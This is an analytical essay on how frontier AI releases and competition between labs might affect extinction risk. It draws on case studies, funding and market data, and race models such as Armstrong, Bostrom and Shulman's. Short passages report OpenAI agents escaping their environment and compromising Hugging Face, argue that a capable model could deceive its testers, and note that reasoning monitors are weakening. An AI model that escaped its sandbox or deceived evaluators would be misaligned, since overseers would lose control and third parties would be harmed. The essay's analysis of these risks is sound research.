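# Commercial AI releases, competition between labs and extinction risk: when releasing first can be justified

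## How a product could affect the risk of extinction

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sometimes one of them finishes a model that no rival can match, and has to decide whether to put it on the market. Some researchers believe that these decisions affect humanity's chances of survival, partly because a launch changes how other labs behave, which in turn changes the odds of a disaster.

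Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in early 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (security holes unknown to the software's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human help. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic explained that it would not sell the model to the public and would give it only to a limited set of partners, for cyber defence. Its stated reason was that attackers could misuse the same skills. Waiting was also risky. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the partner programme, Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. A lab in this position might spur its rivals on by selling first, but if it holds back, a less careful rival might sell first.

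Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, breaks the argument for extinction risk into three claims: a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world; developers could build one in the not-too-distant future; and unless they align its goals with human values, it may develop quite different goals and put those first. Developers cannot simply write in the right goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed": a simple optimisation step, repeated on enormous computers, produces a system that nobody fully understands and that may fail to apply its training to new situations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*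 (2026). This figure is one expert's judgement, and no experiment could measure it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to a public statement on extinction signed by heads of leading labs, questions whether the threat is as pressing as pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and argues that signatories who believe it is should shut down their data centres. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people are wrong to dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He sees the main danger as the power that such systems would confer and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies.

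### The argument in four links

A model on sale today need not be able to kill anyone for its launch to matter. The argument about competition runs as follows:

1. A launch changes what rival labs know and what they want.
2. The rivals then invest more and move faster.
3. Their haste cuts safety work, or leaves less time for it.
4. Less safety work raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

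A product launch could affect the risk of extinction through what rivals learn from it. It can show them that a capability is within reach and that customers will pay for it; ChatGPT's debut in November 2022 is the usual example. Rivals may also learn something of how the model works through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs design products to limit this. Pachocki mentions it as a secondary reason why OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its o1-preview model from users. But a rival that already has an equivalent model and a date for selling it learns little from another lab's launch, so in that case the launch would have little effect on the risk by this route.

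Even if rivals learn something from a launch and want to catch up, they may be unable to go faster. Pachocki attributes progress in AI mainly to computing power, and adds that new algorithms also tend to come with access to it. If he is right, a lab that already uses every chip it can get has to buy more before it can speed up, and a launch may take a long time to affect anyone's models.

The third link has two forms, which people often confuse. In one, a hurried lab skips or shortens its tests. In the other, the lab does everything it would otherwise have done, but the field has fewer years before dangerous systems arrive. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes the second form: the faster AI advances, the less time researchers have to learn how to align it. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, making the same point: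 "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds [a solution] in time". *A Race to Extinction* adds that a race need not be real to do harm. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and built up their arsenal, although the United States was ahead.

People inside the labs have a serious reply to this. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* maintained that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Pachocki gives two examples. Training on human feedback, which made early assistants usable, was also an advance in alignment, and researchers could begin to monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. If safety research needs strong models to work on, faster progress also brings some of the safety work forward, though perhaps not enough of it. Pachocki warns that alignment may not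 advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence, and that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is diminishing as models improve. His examples therefore weaken the third link but don't refute it.

Some people deny the last link, that the quality of safety work affects the risk of extinction, though it looks like common sense. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question whether efforts to make AI safe help at all, and Nielsen argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards the capabilities he fears. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and that a clever enough model could deceive its testers. If so, a lab that drops some tests under pressure loses less protection than one would think, though Häggström himself concludes that the labs should stop. But weak control has had consequences in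 at least one case. In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. By Pachocki's account, the agents did not manipulate people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. The incident was very far from extinction, but it makes it harder to argue that the quality of safety work is irrelevant.

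The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. (The 70% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and in practice each link holds to a degree.) An unlikely chain can still matter because the harm at the end of it is so large. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He applies this to the danger from a released model itself, but the arithmetic is the same for a danger that arises through rivals. He does not treat the figure as decisive, because decision theorists have not settled how far to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss.

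### From training to general release

"Release" can refer to several acts, and rivals have different reasons to react to each. Anthropic did nearly all of them with its Mythos models within a few months.

Labs train a model before they release it, and a lab that tells nobody about a new model gives its competitors little to respond to. In practice, though, labs talk about their unreleased models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Customers could not buy the model, but every rival learned from the announcement what was possible.

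The next stage is internal use, in which a lab runs the model for its own work. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before this stage. It then opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. Internal use can speed up a lab's work even when it has no product planned. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025, and that agents now handled much of the troubleshooting for which teams used to hold office hours. However, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Internal use is also hard to avoid altogether because, as Häggström points out, a lab has to give a model to its own testers before anyone can test it.

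In a restricted release, the lab gives the model only to chosen organisations, usually for a stated purpose. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic named eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. The partners included Microsoft and Google, which trains frontier models of its own, and the terms limited all of them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also published the model's test scores. Its competitors therefore knew a good deal about Mythos Preview, but their customers could not switch to it.

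General release makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that automatic safeguards send certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, to a weaker model. On the same day Anthropic offered a small group of users Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, so a general and a restricted release can run side by side. Anthropic says Fable 5 beat the competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark.

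If a lab decides not to sell a model, its rivals have one less reason to speed up their own work, because the model doesn't threaten their income. They still have another reason if the lab publishes its results.

### Three meanings of "acceleration"

People who warn that a launch "accelerates" AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The word can mean that dangerous systems arrive earlier. This matters even if labs do no less safety work, because legislatures need time to pass laws, governments need time to negotiate, and the owners of critical software need time to repair it. Altman (2026) makes a related point in *Our principles*, where he defends OpenAI's step-by-step release of models on the grounds that society needs time to adjust to each level of capability.

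It can also mean more investment in the field. Investment is the easiest of the three to observe but the hardest to interpret, because the money may buy chips that speed up the next model, or it may pay for sales staff or safety research.

Finally, it can mean that a smaller share of the effort goes to safety. Imagine a lab that spends $1 billion a year, $100 million of it on safety. A rival's launch alarms the lab's investors, who double its budget. Safety spending rises by half, to $150 million, but its share of the budget falls from 10% to 7.5%. Whether the world is now safer depends on whether the safety problem grows with the capability of the models, and most of those who worry about extinction think it does. OpenAI appears to have had something similar in mind when it wrote, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase.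 But that ratio compares results, so a lab could improve it while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

### Early statements of the worry

OpenAI put this concern in writing in its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

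The promise in OpenAI's Charter applies only near the end of the race and only towards a rival that OpenAI judges to be careful. It places no limit on ordinary product launches before then. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capability, on the ground that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat the promise. Instead, he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

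Five years after the Charter, OpenAI applied this worry to GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, defined "acceleration risk" as the risk that racing leads to a decline in safety standards, the spread of bad norms and accelerated AI timelines, each of which makes AI more dangerous to society. In the terms used above, this definition covers earlier arrival and partly covers neglect of safety, but leaves out money.

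OpenAI cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch. It also recruited forecasters who had done well in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch would affect signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicity quieter than GPT-3's. OpenAI cautioned that quiet publicity has limited effect when a new capability is easy for anyone to try. A separate analysis found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand for competing products there. OpenAI published the direction of the forecast effects but not their size, and called its method experimental, so the exercise is only weak evidence for the first two links. It does show that a leading lab took those links seriously enough to consult forecasters about them, though it launched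 without the further delay.

As of December 2026, the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in late November that the gap was large at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

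## What rival labs did after major releases

A launch can affect other labs in at least five ways. It can show that customers will pay, show that a method works, bring in revenue for the next model, put pressure on rivals through their investors and staff, and give rivals outputs to train on. A lab that wants to sell a model without setting off a race can prevent some of these effects but not others. Its two main options are a general release with little publicity and a restricted release like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview.

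### Five channels from a launch to a rival

Before a product exists, labs can only guess how many people want it, and a successful launch shows all of them that the demand is there. ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Carta, a company that manages share records for start-ups. Quieter publicity would not have hidden that demand, because OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview" and users spread the word themselves. A restricted release reveals less, since a few dozen organisations using a model for one purpose are little guide to the mass market. Labs in 2026 already know that people will pay for a chatbot, so this effect now matters mainly for new kinds of product.

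Rivals can learn that a technical approach works even if the lab releases no product. Competitors learned this from Anthropic's published test scores for Mythos Preview when very few people could use the model. Releasing a model generally without publishing scores would hardly conceal more, because outside firms test any model on general sale. A lab can withhold this information only by keeping the model's capabilities secret. Rivals also learn more when a lab discloses more. They can tell from a high score that something is possible, but with published weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) they can run the model and study how it works.

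A launch brings in revenue that pays for a stronger model, which rival labs then have to match. Some of that revenue would otherwise have gone to those rivals. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed every model sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and newer models from other labs took about four-fifths of what it lost. OpenRouter buyers can switch models by changing one line of code, so most other customers probably leave more slowly. Still, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train pays for itself only if, a month after launch, it is earning revenue at an annual rate of about three times that cost.

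When one lab launches a model, its rivals have a reason to move faster but less money to do it with. A quiet launch may slow the first mover's revenue. A restricted release cuts off most of that revenue, which is one reason labs find restricted releases expensive.

Pressure from investors is easier to document. Aakrit Prasad, whose start-up AptEdge had used AI for customer service since 2019, told Carta that in early 2023 investors would not meet founders unless their products were "generative AI-powered". He regarded generative AI as only the last step of his product, "but investors wanted to see that". Staff can also push for a response, as they did at Google after ChatGPT. A quiet launch may delay this pressure until the press notices. A restricted release does not remove it, because investors and engineers care about what a competitor can do as well as what it sells.

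The last channel is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, notes that Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. Those exchanges concerned tool use, coding and reasoning in long tasks, the areas where Moonshot later reported Kimi K3's strongest results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data, and the accusations remain contested.

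Copying is also less effective than it sounds. A student model trained on a teacher's answers sees only the situations that the teacher got into, so when it makes a mistake the teacher didn't make, it has no example of how to recover. If the student departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure over T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε at 1%, that is about 10% for a ten-step task and 63% for a hundred-step task. Labs also hide their models' written reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. Taboga does not think either point settles the matter, since a rival may get close to a frontier model's test scores by distillation even if its own model handles long tasks badly.

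Anyone with an account can still distill a model that was launched quietly, but a restricted release prevents nearly all distillation if the partners keep to their terms.

### ChatGPT and the sixteen weeks after it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its free chat window, which anyone could use, was new, but OpenAI had adapted the underlying model from GPT-3.5, a series that finished training early that year and that other companies were already building into their software. Specialists therefore learned much more from the launch about demand than about the technology.

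Google already had a comparable system in LaMDA, a conversational model it had announced in May 2021 but had let the public try only in limited demonstrations. CNBC reported in December 2022 that employees at a company-wide meeting asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, and that executives defended their caution by saying a faulty chatbot could damage the company's reputation.

The caution did not last. Later that month the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had moved teams, including people from the trust and safety department, onto new AI products. In January 2023 the paper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year, a fast track for fairness and ethics reviews of AI products, and a "recalibrated" level of acceptable risk. Google announced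 its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

Microsoft's actions are harder to interpret. It was OpenAI's investor and partner, and on 23 January it announced a further investment of several billion dollars. On 7 February it put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Work on both seems to have begun before ChatGPT's release. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding, and Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model in summer 2022.

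That model was GPT-4, which OpenAI launched under its own name on 14 March. Anthropic released Claude, a chatbot it had held back in 2022, on the same day. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for launch since early August 2022, so ChatGPT's success cannot be the reason GPT-4 existed. That success may have affected how eagerly OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-4.

Google's change of course is the best evidence in this episode that a launch altered a rival's behaviour. Google had the model, the staff and a stated reason to wait, but its management stopped waiting within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Besides the timing, press accounts describe managers reassigning people and rewriting review procedures in response to ChatGPT. The change is also relevant to safety, because Google planned to speed up its ethics reviews and moved some trust and safety staff to product work. The reports of reorganisation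 don't show whether Bard was less safe as a result.

### The money that followed

Funding figures seem to show an even larger effect, partly because investment in non-AI companies fell. Carta found that AI companies' share of all Series A money (usually a start-up's first large round of investment) rose from 10% in the last quarter of 2022 to 27% in the first quarter of 2023. AI companies raised $754 million, 58% more than in the quarter before, while other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, a fall of 54%.

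Most of the jump in AI's share therefore came from the collapse in funding for other companies. If that funding had stayed level, the same $754 million would have lifted AI's share to only about 14%. AI funding did rise, which is more impressive in a bad market, but the increase was less than $300 million. It was spread over early-stage companies, many of which were building applications on other firms' models. Such funding has little direct effect on how fast a frontier lab can train its next system.

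PitchBook, a market research firm, estimated that generative AI start-ups raised about $27 billion in 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants invested more in generative AI startups than VCs this year* (2023), Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied about two-thirds of that ($18 billion). The biggest deal was Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, a significant part of which came as Azure cloud computing. Such a deal can speed up research directly, because frontier labs need to buy computing power more than anything else.

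Yet that one deal made up more than a third of the year's total, and the two companies were already negotiating before ChatGPT came out. The launch may have made the deal larger or quicker.

Some of the remaining money helped create or strengthen rivals. In June 2023 Microsoft put $1.3 billion into Inflection AI, as Asia Business Daily's *US Big Tech Becomes Largest Investor in AI Startups* reports. Mistral AI, a French company founded four weeks earlier, raised more than $100 million the same month. These investments fit the claim that a successful product attracts money and competitors. Nobody knows how much the same investors would have spent if OpenAI had waited another year to release ChatGPT. Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's Claude already existed, and one of them might have set off a similar boom a little later.

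### What share prices can and cannot show

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, found that the release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the share prices of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. Shareholders might have been expected to react if ChatGPT threatened these companies. Terada used an event study, a standard method in finance. The researcher estimates how a company's shares would have moved on a given day from the wider market's movement, subtracts this from how they actually moved, and tests whether the difference (the "abnormal return") is larger than ordinary noise.

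Microsoft's investments in OpenAI did not move Microsoft's shares significantly either. But its shares rose abnormally when it announced that it would build OpenAI's technology into Bing and its Edge browser, and Apple's did when it announced the same for the iPhone's operating system. Terada concludes that OpenAI strengthened the big firms' existing businesses more than it competed with them.

This counts against the idea that ChatGPT caused instant panic, but it is little help in judging whether rivals sped up. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If investors thought chatbots would take some of Google's search revenue but also open up a new market of about the same value, Google's shares would hardly move, even though its managers would have good reason to work faster. Share prices also don't measure how thoroughly companies test their models, and in 2022 some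 of the labs closest to the frontier were private companies with no publicly traded shares.

Short event studies can also miss much of the market's reaction, because they cover only the days around an announcement. ChatGPT's importance, for example, became clear over weeks. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but by Taboga's account the main fall in share prices came between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated.

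Studies that compare many firms do find reactions to AI launches. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. Around releases by frontier labs, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences. They also cite earlier work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found that firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI outperformed less exposed firms by about 5% after ChatGPT's release. These results are compatible with Terada's, because investors may have revised their views of which companies across the economy would gain from AI without revising their views of five very large companies that stood both to gain and to lose.

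### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate the launch's effect through the forecasting exercise described earlier. The results favoured a further six months' delay and quieter publicity. How reliable they are depends partly on the exercise's design.

The forecasters had track records in forecasting competitions, so they were experts in prediction but not necessarily in AI. OpenAI asked them how changing the launch's timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. OpenAI did not report a separate result for commercialisation, which might have shown whether a restricted release would help.

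OpenAI never published the number of forecasters, their names, the indicators, the probabilities or the size of any effect. Without the size, nobody can tell whether a six-month wait would have given the world five more months or five more days. The finding on delay may also partly reflect when the indicators were measured. If an indicator was, say, the number of competing products by the end of 2023, a later launch would lower it simply by giving rivals less time to react before the count, and they might then have caught up in 2024.

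The forecasts about delay also cannot be checked, because OpenAI did not delay. Events could have tested only the forecasts for the actual launch, and OpenAI did not release those forecasts.

OpenAI based its caution about the limits of quiet publicity on "recent deployments". It did not name them, but the most likely example is ChatGPT, launched less than four months earlier as a research preview. In a separate analysis of international effects, OpenAI also listed factors that could speed up AI development regardless of how a lab handles its launch, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and know-how passed between scientists. The forecasts are therefore best read as informed opinion that launches matter at the margin, and they cannot show how much launches matter compared with other factors.

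### How US labs answered DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two more recent releases came from Chinese labs, with American labs as the rivals. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both came close to the best American models of their day, and both developers published the weights, but the prices differed. R1 cost $0.55 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview. K3 cost $3, more than several slightly weaker models and roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

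Share prices fell by similar amounts overall, but different companies took the losses:

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

Taboga thinks Nvidia's shares fell because investors expected labs to need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. K3 gave investors no such reason to expect lower demand for chips. It added one more supplier at the existing price, which hurt other Chinese labs selling similar models. He treats the figures as descriptive, since both periods overlapped with earnings season and the second also coincided with a wider revaluation of chip companies and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

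The aftermath of R1 suggests that share prices are an unreliable guide to how labs will behave. Spending on computing power rose, although investors had briefly expected R1 to reduce it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. The closed models of the four leading American labs fell from 64% to 23% of use on the platform, but their absolute use grew nearly fortyfold. R1 may have contributed to this growth by making AI cheaper and so more widely used, but many other factors also contributed.

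American companies also released open-weight models. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, more than six months after R1. Taboga lists Google's Gemma models as part of the same response, although Google released the first of them in February 2024, before R1. GPT-OSS was small and fast enough to run on consumer hardware, so it competed with R1 on openness and cost without advancing the frontier. Even if R1 prompted its release, this response was different from rushing to build more dangerous systems.

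*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that R1 also put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American lab's release process. A restricted release could not have done this. After R1, an American lab that held back a comparable model could expect to keep it from other people for less time.

Rivals responded to K3 much faster. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3's release, and it overtook K3 to top a widely used ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Moonshot had more customers than it could serve and had to pause new subscriptions, so many people could not yet buy K3 from Moonshot when its rivals responded.

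A lab cannot train, test and launch a frontier model in a few days. OpenAI spent more than seven months preparing GPT-4 for launch. Anthropic must have built Opus 5 before it saw K3, so K3 could at most have changed the launch date. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve to respond to competitors' releases. Taboga found the sequence consistent with this but knew of no public evidence that confirmed it. The later reports that OpenAI and Anthropic hold much stronger models than they sell make a reserve more plausible. However, the employees in those reports were worried about safety and did not describe a plan to time launches against competitors.

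### Releases one week apart

Zhang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on timing. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter, largely from archived web pages, and recorded when each model appeared. They counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it entered the market. Thirty such models appeared in the part of the sample from February 2024 to May 2026. Anthropic released eight of them and had the largest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. Its median frontier release came one week after a rival's frontier release.

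The median gap was only one week, which the paper takes as a sign that the leader keeps its position by releasing. If the other 22 frontier models had arrived at random over those 116 weeks, there would have been one about every five weeks, and half of all randomly chosen dates would have fallen within four weeks of the latest one. By this rough calculation, a median gap of one week is shorter than chance would usually produce. But the result depends on which models count as rivals. Models in the top quarter for capability arrived at a rate of 0.54 a week, and at that rate half of all random dates fall within about nine days of the latest release. The median is also based on only eight releases, so changing two or three dates could shift it a good deal.

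The inference is weaker still because release dates are not random. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a cluster around the Lunar New Year of 2026, when Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched new models within six weeks. Chinese companies aim for the holiday because people spend more time online then. Two labs that target the same holiday will launch close together even if neither knows the other's plans. Labs may also depend on the same generation of chips, and so finish training at about the same time.

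The order of two launches also doesn't show who reacted to whom. A lab that hears of a competitor's plans may hurry to launch first, and the competitor would then appear to be following when it launches a week later on the date it had already chosen. Even the date of a release can be ambiguous. Moonshot offered access to K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later, so a rival launch on 20 July would fall between the two. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and when a given group of users can run it.

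The same dataset shows how timing can mislead. An existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival model appeared, but it also fell by about 21% on average in the few four-week periods with no comparable release nearby. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to rivals based on which models gained the share that the older ones lost, rather than on dates. Showing that one launch caused another would likewise require evidence besides dates, such as internal schedules that changed after the first launch or managers' testimony that they had moved a date. The reports about Google in the winter of 2022–23 come close to this, but nothing comparable is public for Anthropic's eight releases.

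### Faster launches and faster research

Even good evidence that one launch hastened another would not show whether any lab's research had sped up. Bard, GPT-4 and Opus 5 looked like responses to earlier launches, but each used technology that its lab already had. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had announced in 2021. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, and Opus 5 must have existed before K3.

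Zhang and colleagues include a simple model of release decisions that helps to separate more frequent launches from faster growth in capability. A lab's capability grows continuously, and the lab launches a new version once the improvement over its current product is large enough to justify the fixed cost of a launch. The interval between launches is the required improvement divided by the rate of growth. A lab whose capability grows by one unit a year and which waits for an improvement of 0.4 units launches about every five months. If competition leads it to settle for 0.2 units, it launches twice as often, but its best internal model at the end of the year is no better than it would have been otherwise.

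The fixed cost in this model includes evaluation and safety work. A lab that cuts this work will find smaller improvements worth launching, so rapid releases could reflect less testing, with research no faster than before. They could also mean that the lab has automated its tests, making them cheaper but no worse. Release dates alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Whether a rival launches an existing model earlier or speeds up its research matters a lot for extinction risk. An earlier launch gives outsiders access sooner and may leave less time for testing, but it does not by itself create a more dangerous system, as faster research does. An earlier launch also brings in users and money sooner, which can help pay for the next round of training, but this takes time because the lab has to raise the money, obtain the chips and train the model.

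In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, the clearest sign that ChatGPT had affected its research as well as its products. Pichai said the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress in AI. The combined laboratory released its first Gemini models that December. By then Google had also had nine months to react to GPT-4, and no public evidence separates the effect of that launch from the effect of ChatGPT's.

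## Why closer competition can reduce safety

Labs have a strong reason to be careful, because causing human extinction would kill their own staff, customers and shareholders. They still have that reason when a rival launches. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races to find out why labs might take more risk anyway. In most of these models, competition makes labs less careful even though they all want to avoid the catastrophe. The models differ on when this happens and whether labs could stop it without outside help.

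### How a lead pays for safety

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

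A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have a high e without hating its competitors, for example because it would go bankrupt if one of them won.

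Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win safely with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

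s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and it also holds for more than two teams if Δ is the gap between the best two.

With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8, even though the leader is no more reckless than before. If the leader stayed at 0.4 with the smaller lead, the follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer that to losing, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2.

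These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for any real lab. Nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead, or a ten-point lead on a benchmark, into units of Δ.

### What a release would have to change

A product launch affects the risk in this model only if it changes the size of the lead, the enmity between teams, the number of teams or what the teams know about each other.

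A launch narrows the lead if it gives rivals outputs to train on or shows them that a method works, but its revenue may widen the lead by paying for more chips. A small change matters less when the lead is large. For example, with enmity at 0.5, a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6 can still choose complete safety.

Enmity rises if rivals conclude from a launch that the winner will take most of the market. With a lead of 0.2, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the risk from 0.6 to 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to assist a careful rival near the end of the race would also reduce enmity if rivals believed it.

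A successful product can also attract new competitors. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly over a range as wide as e, and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average risk with n teams is n/(n + 1). The risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five because the top two are usually closer together when there are more teams. But a newcomer raises the risk only if it ends up near the front, so start-ups that build applications on other firms' models would hardly affect it.

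The least intuitive effect is that information can increase risk. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of 50% when teams know nobody's capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when they know everyone's. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But labs test their own models constantly, so complete ignorance is unrealistic.

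Teams that know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can make a race safer or more dangerous. This knowledge lowers the risk in the example above, but with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. So a lab that publishes its test scores could increase or reduce the danger in this kind of race. The paper's summary is too general when it warns that more information increases the danger.

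### An experiment with paid players

Real people may not reason like the teams in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and included 338 of them in their main analysis. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more than Safe, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

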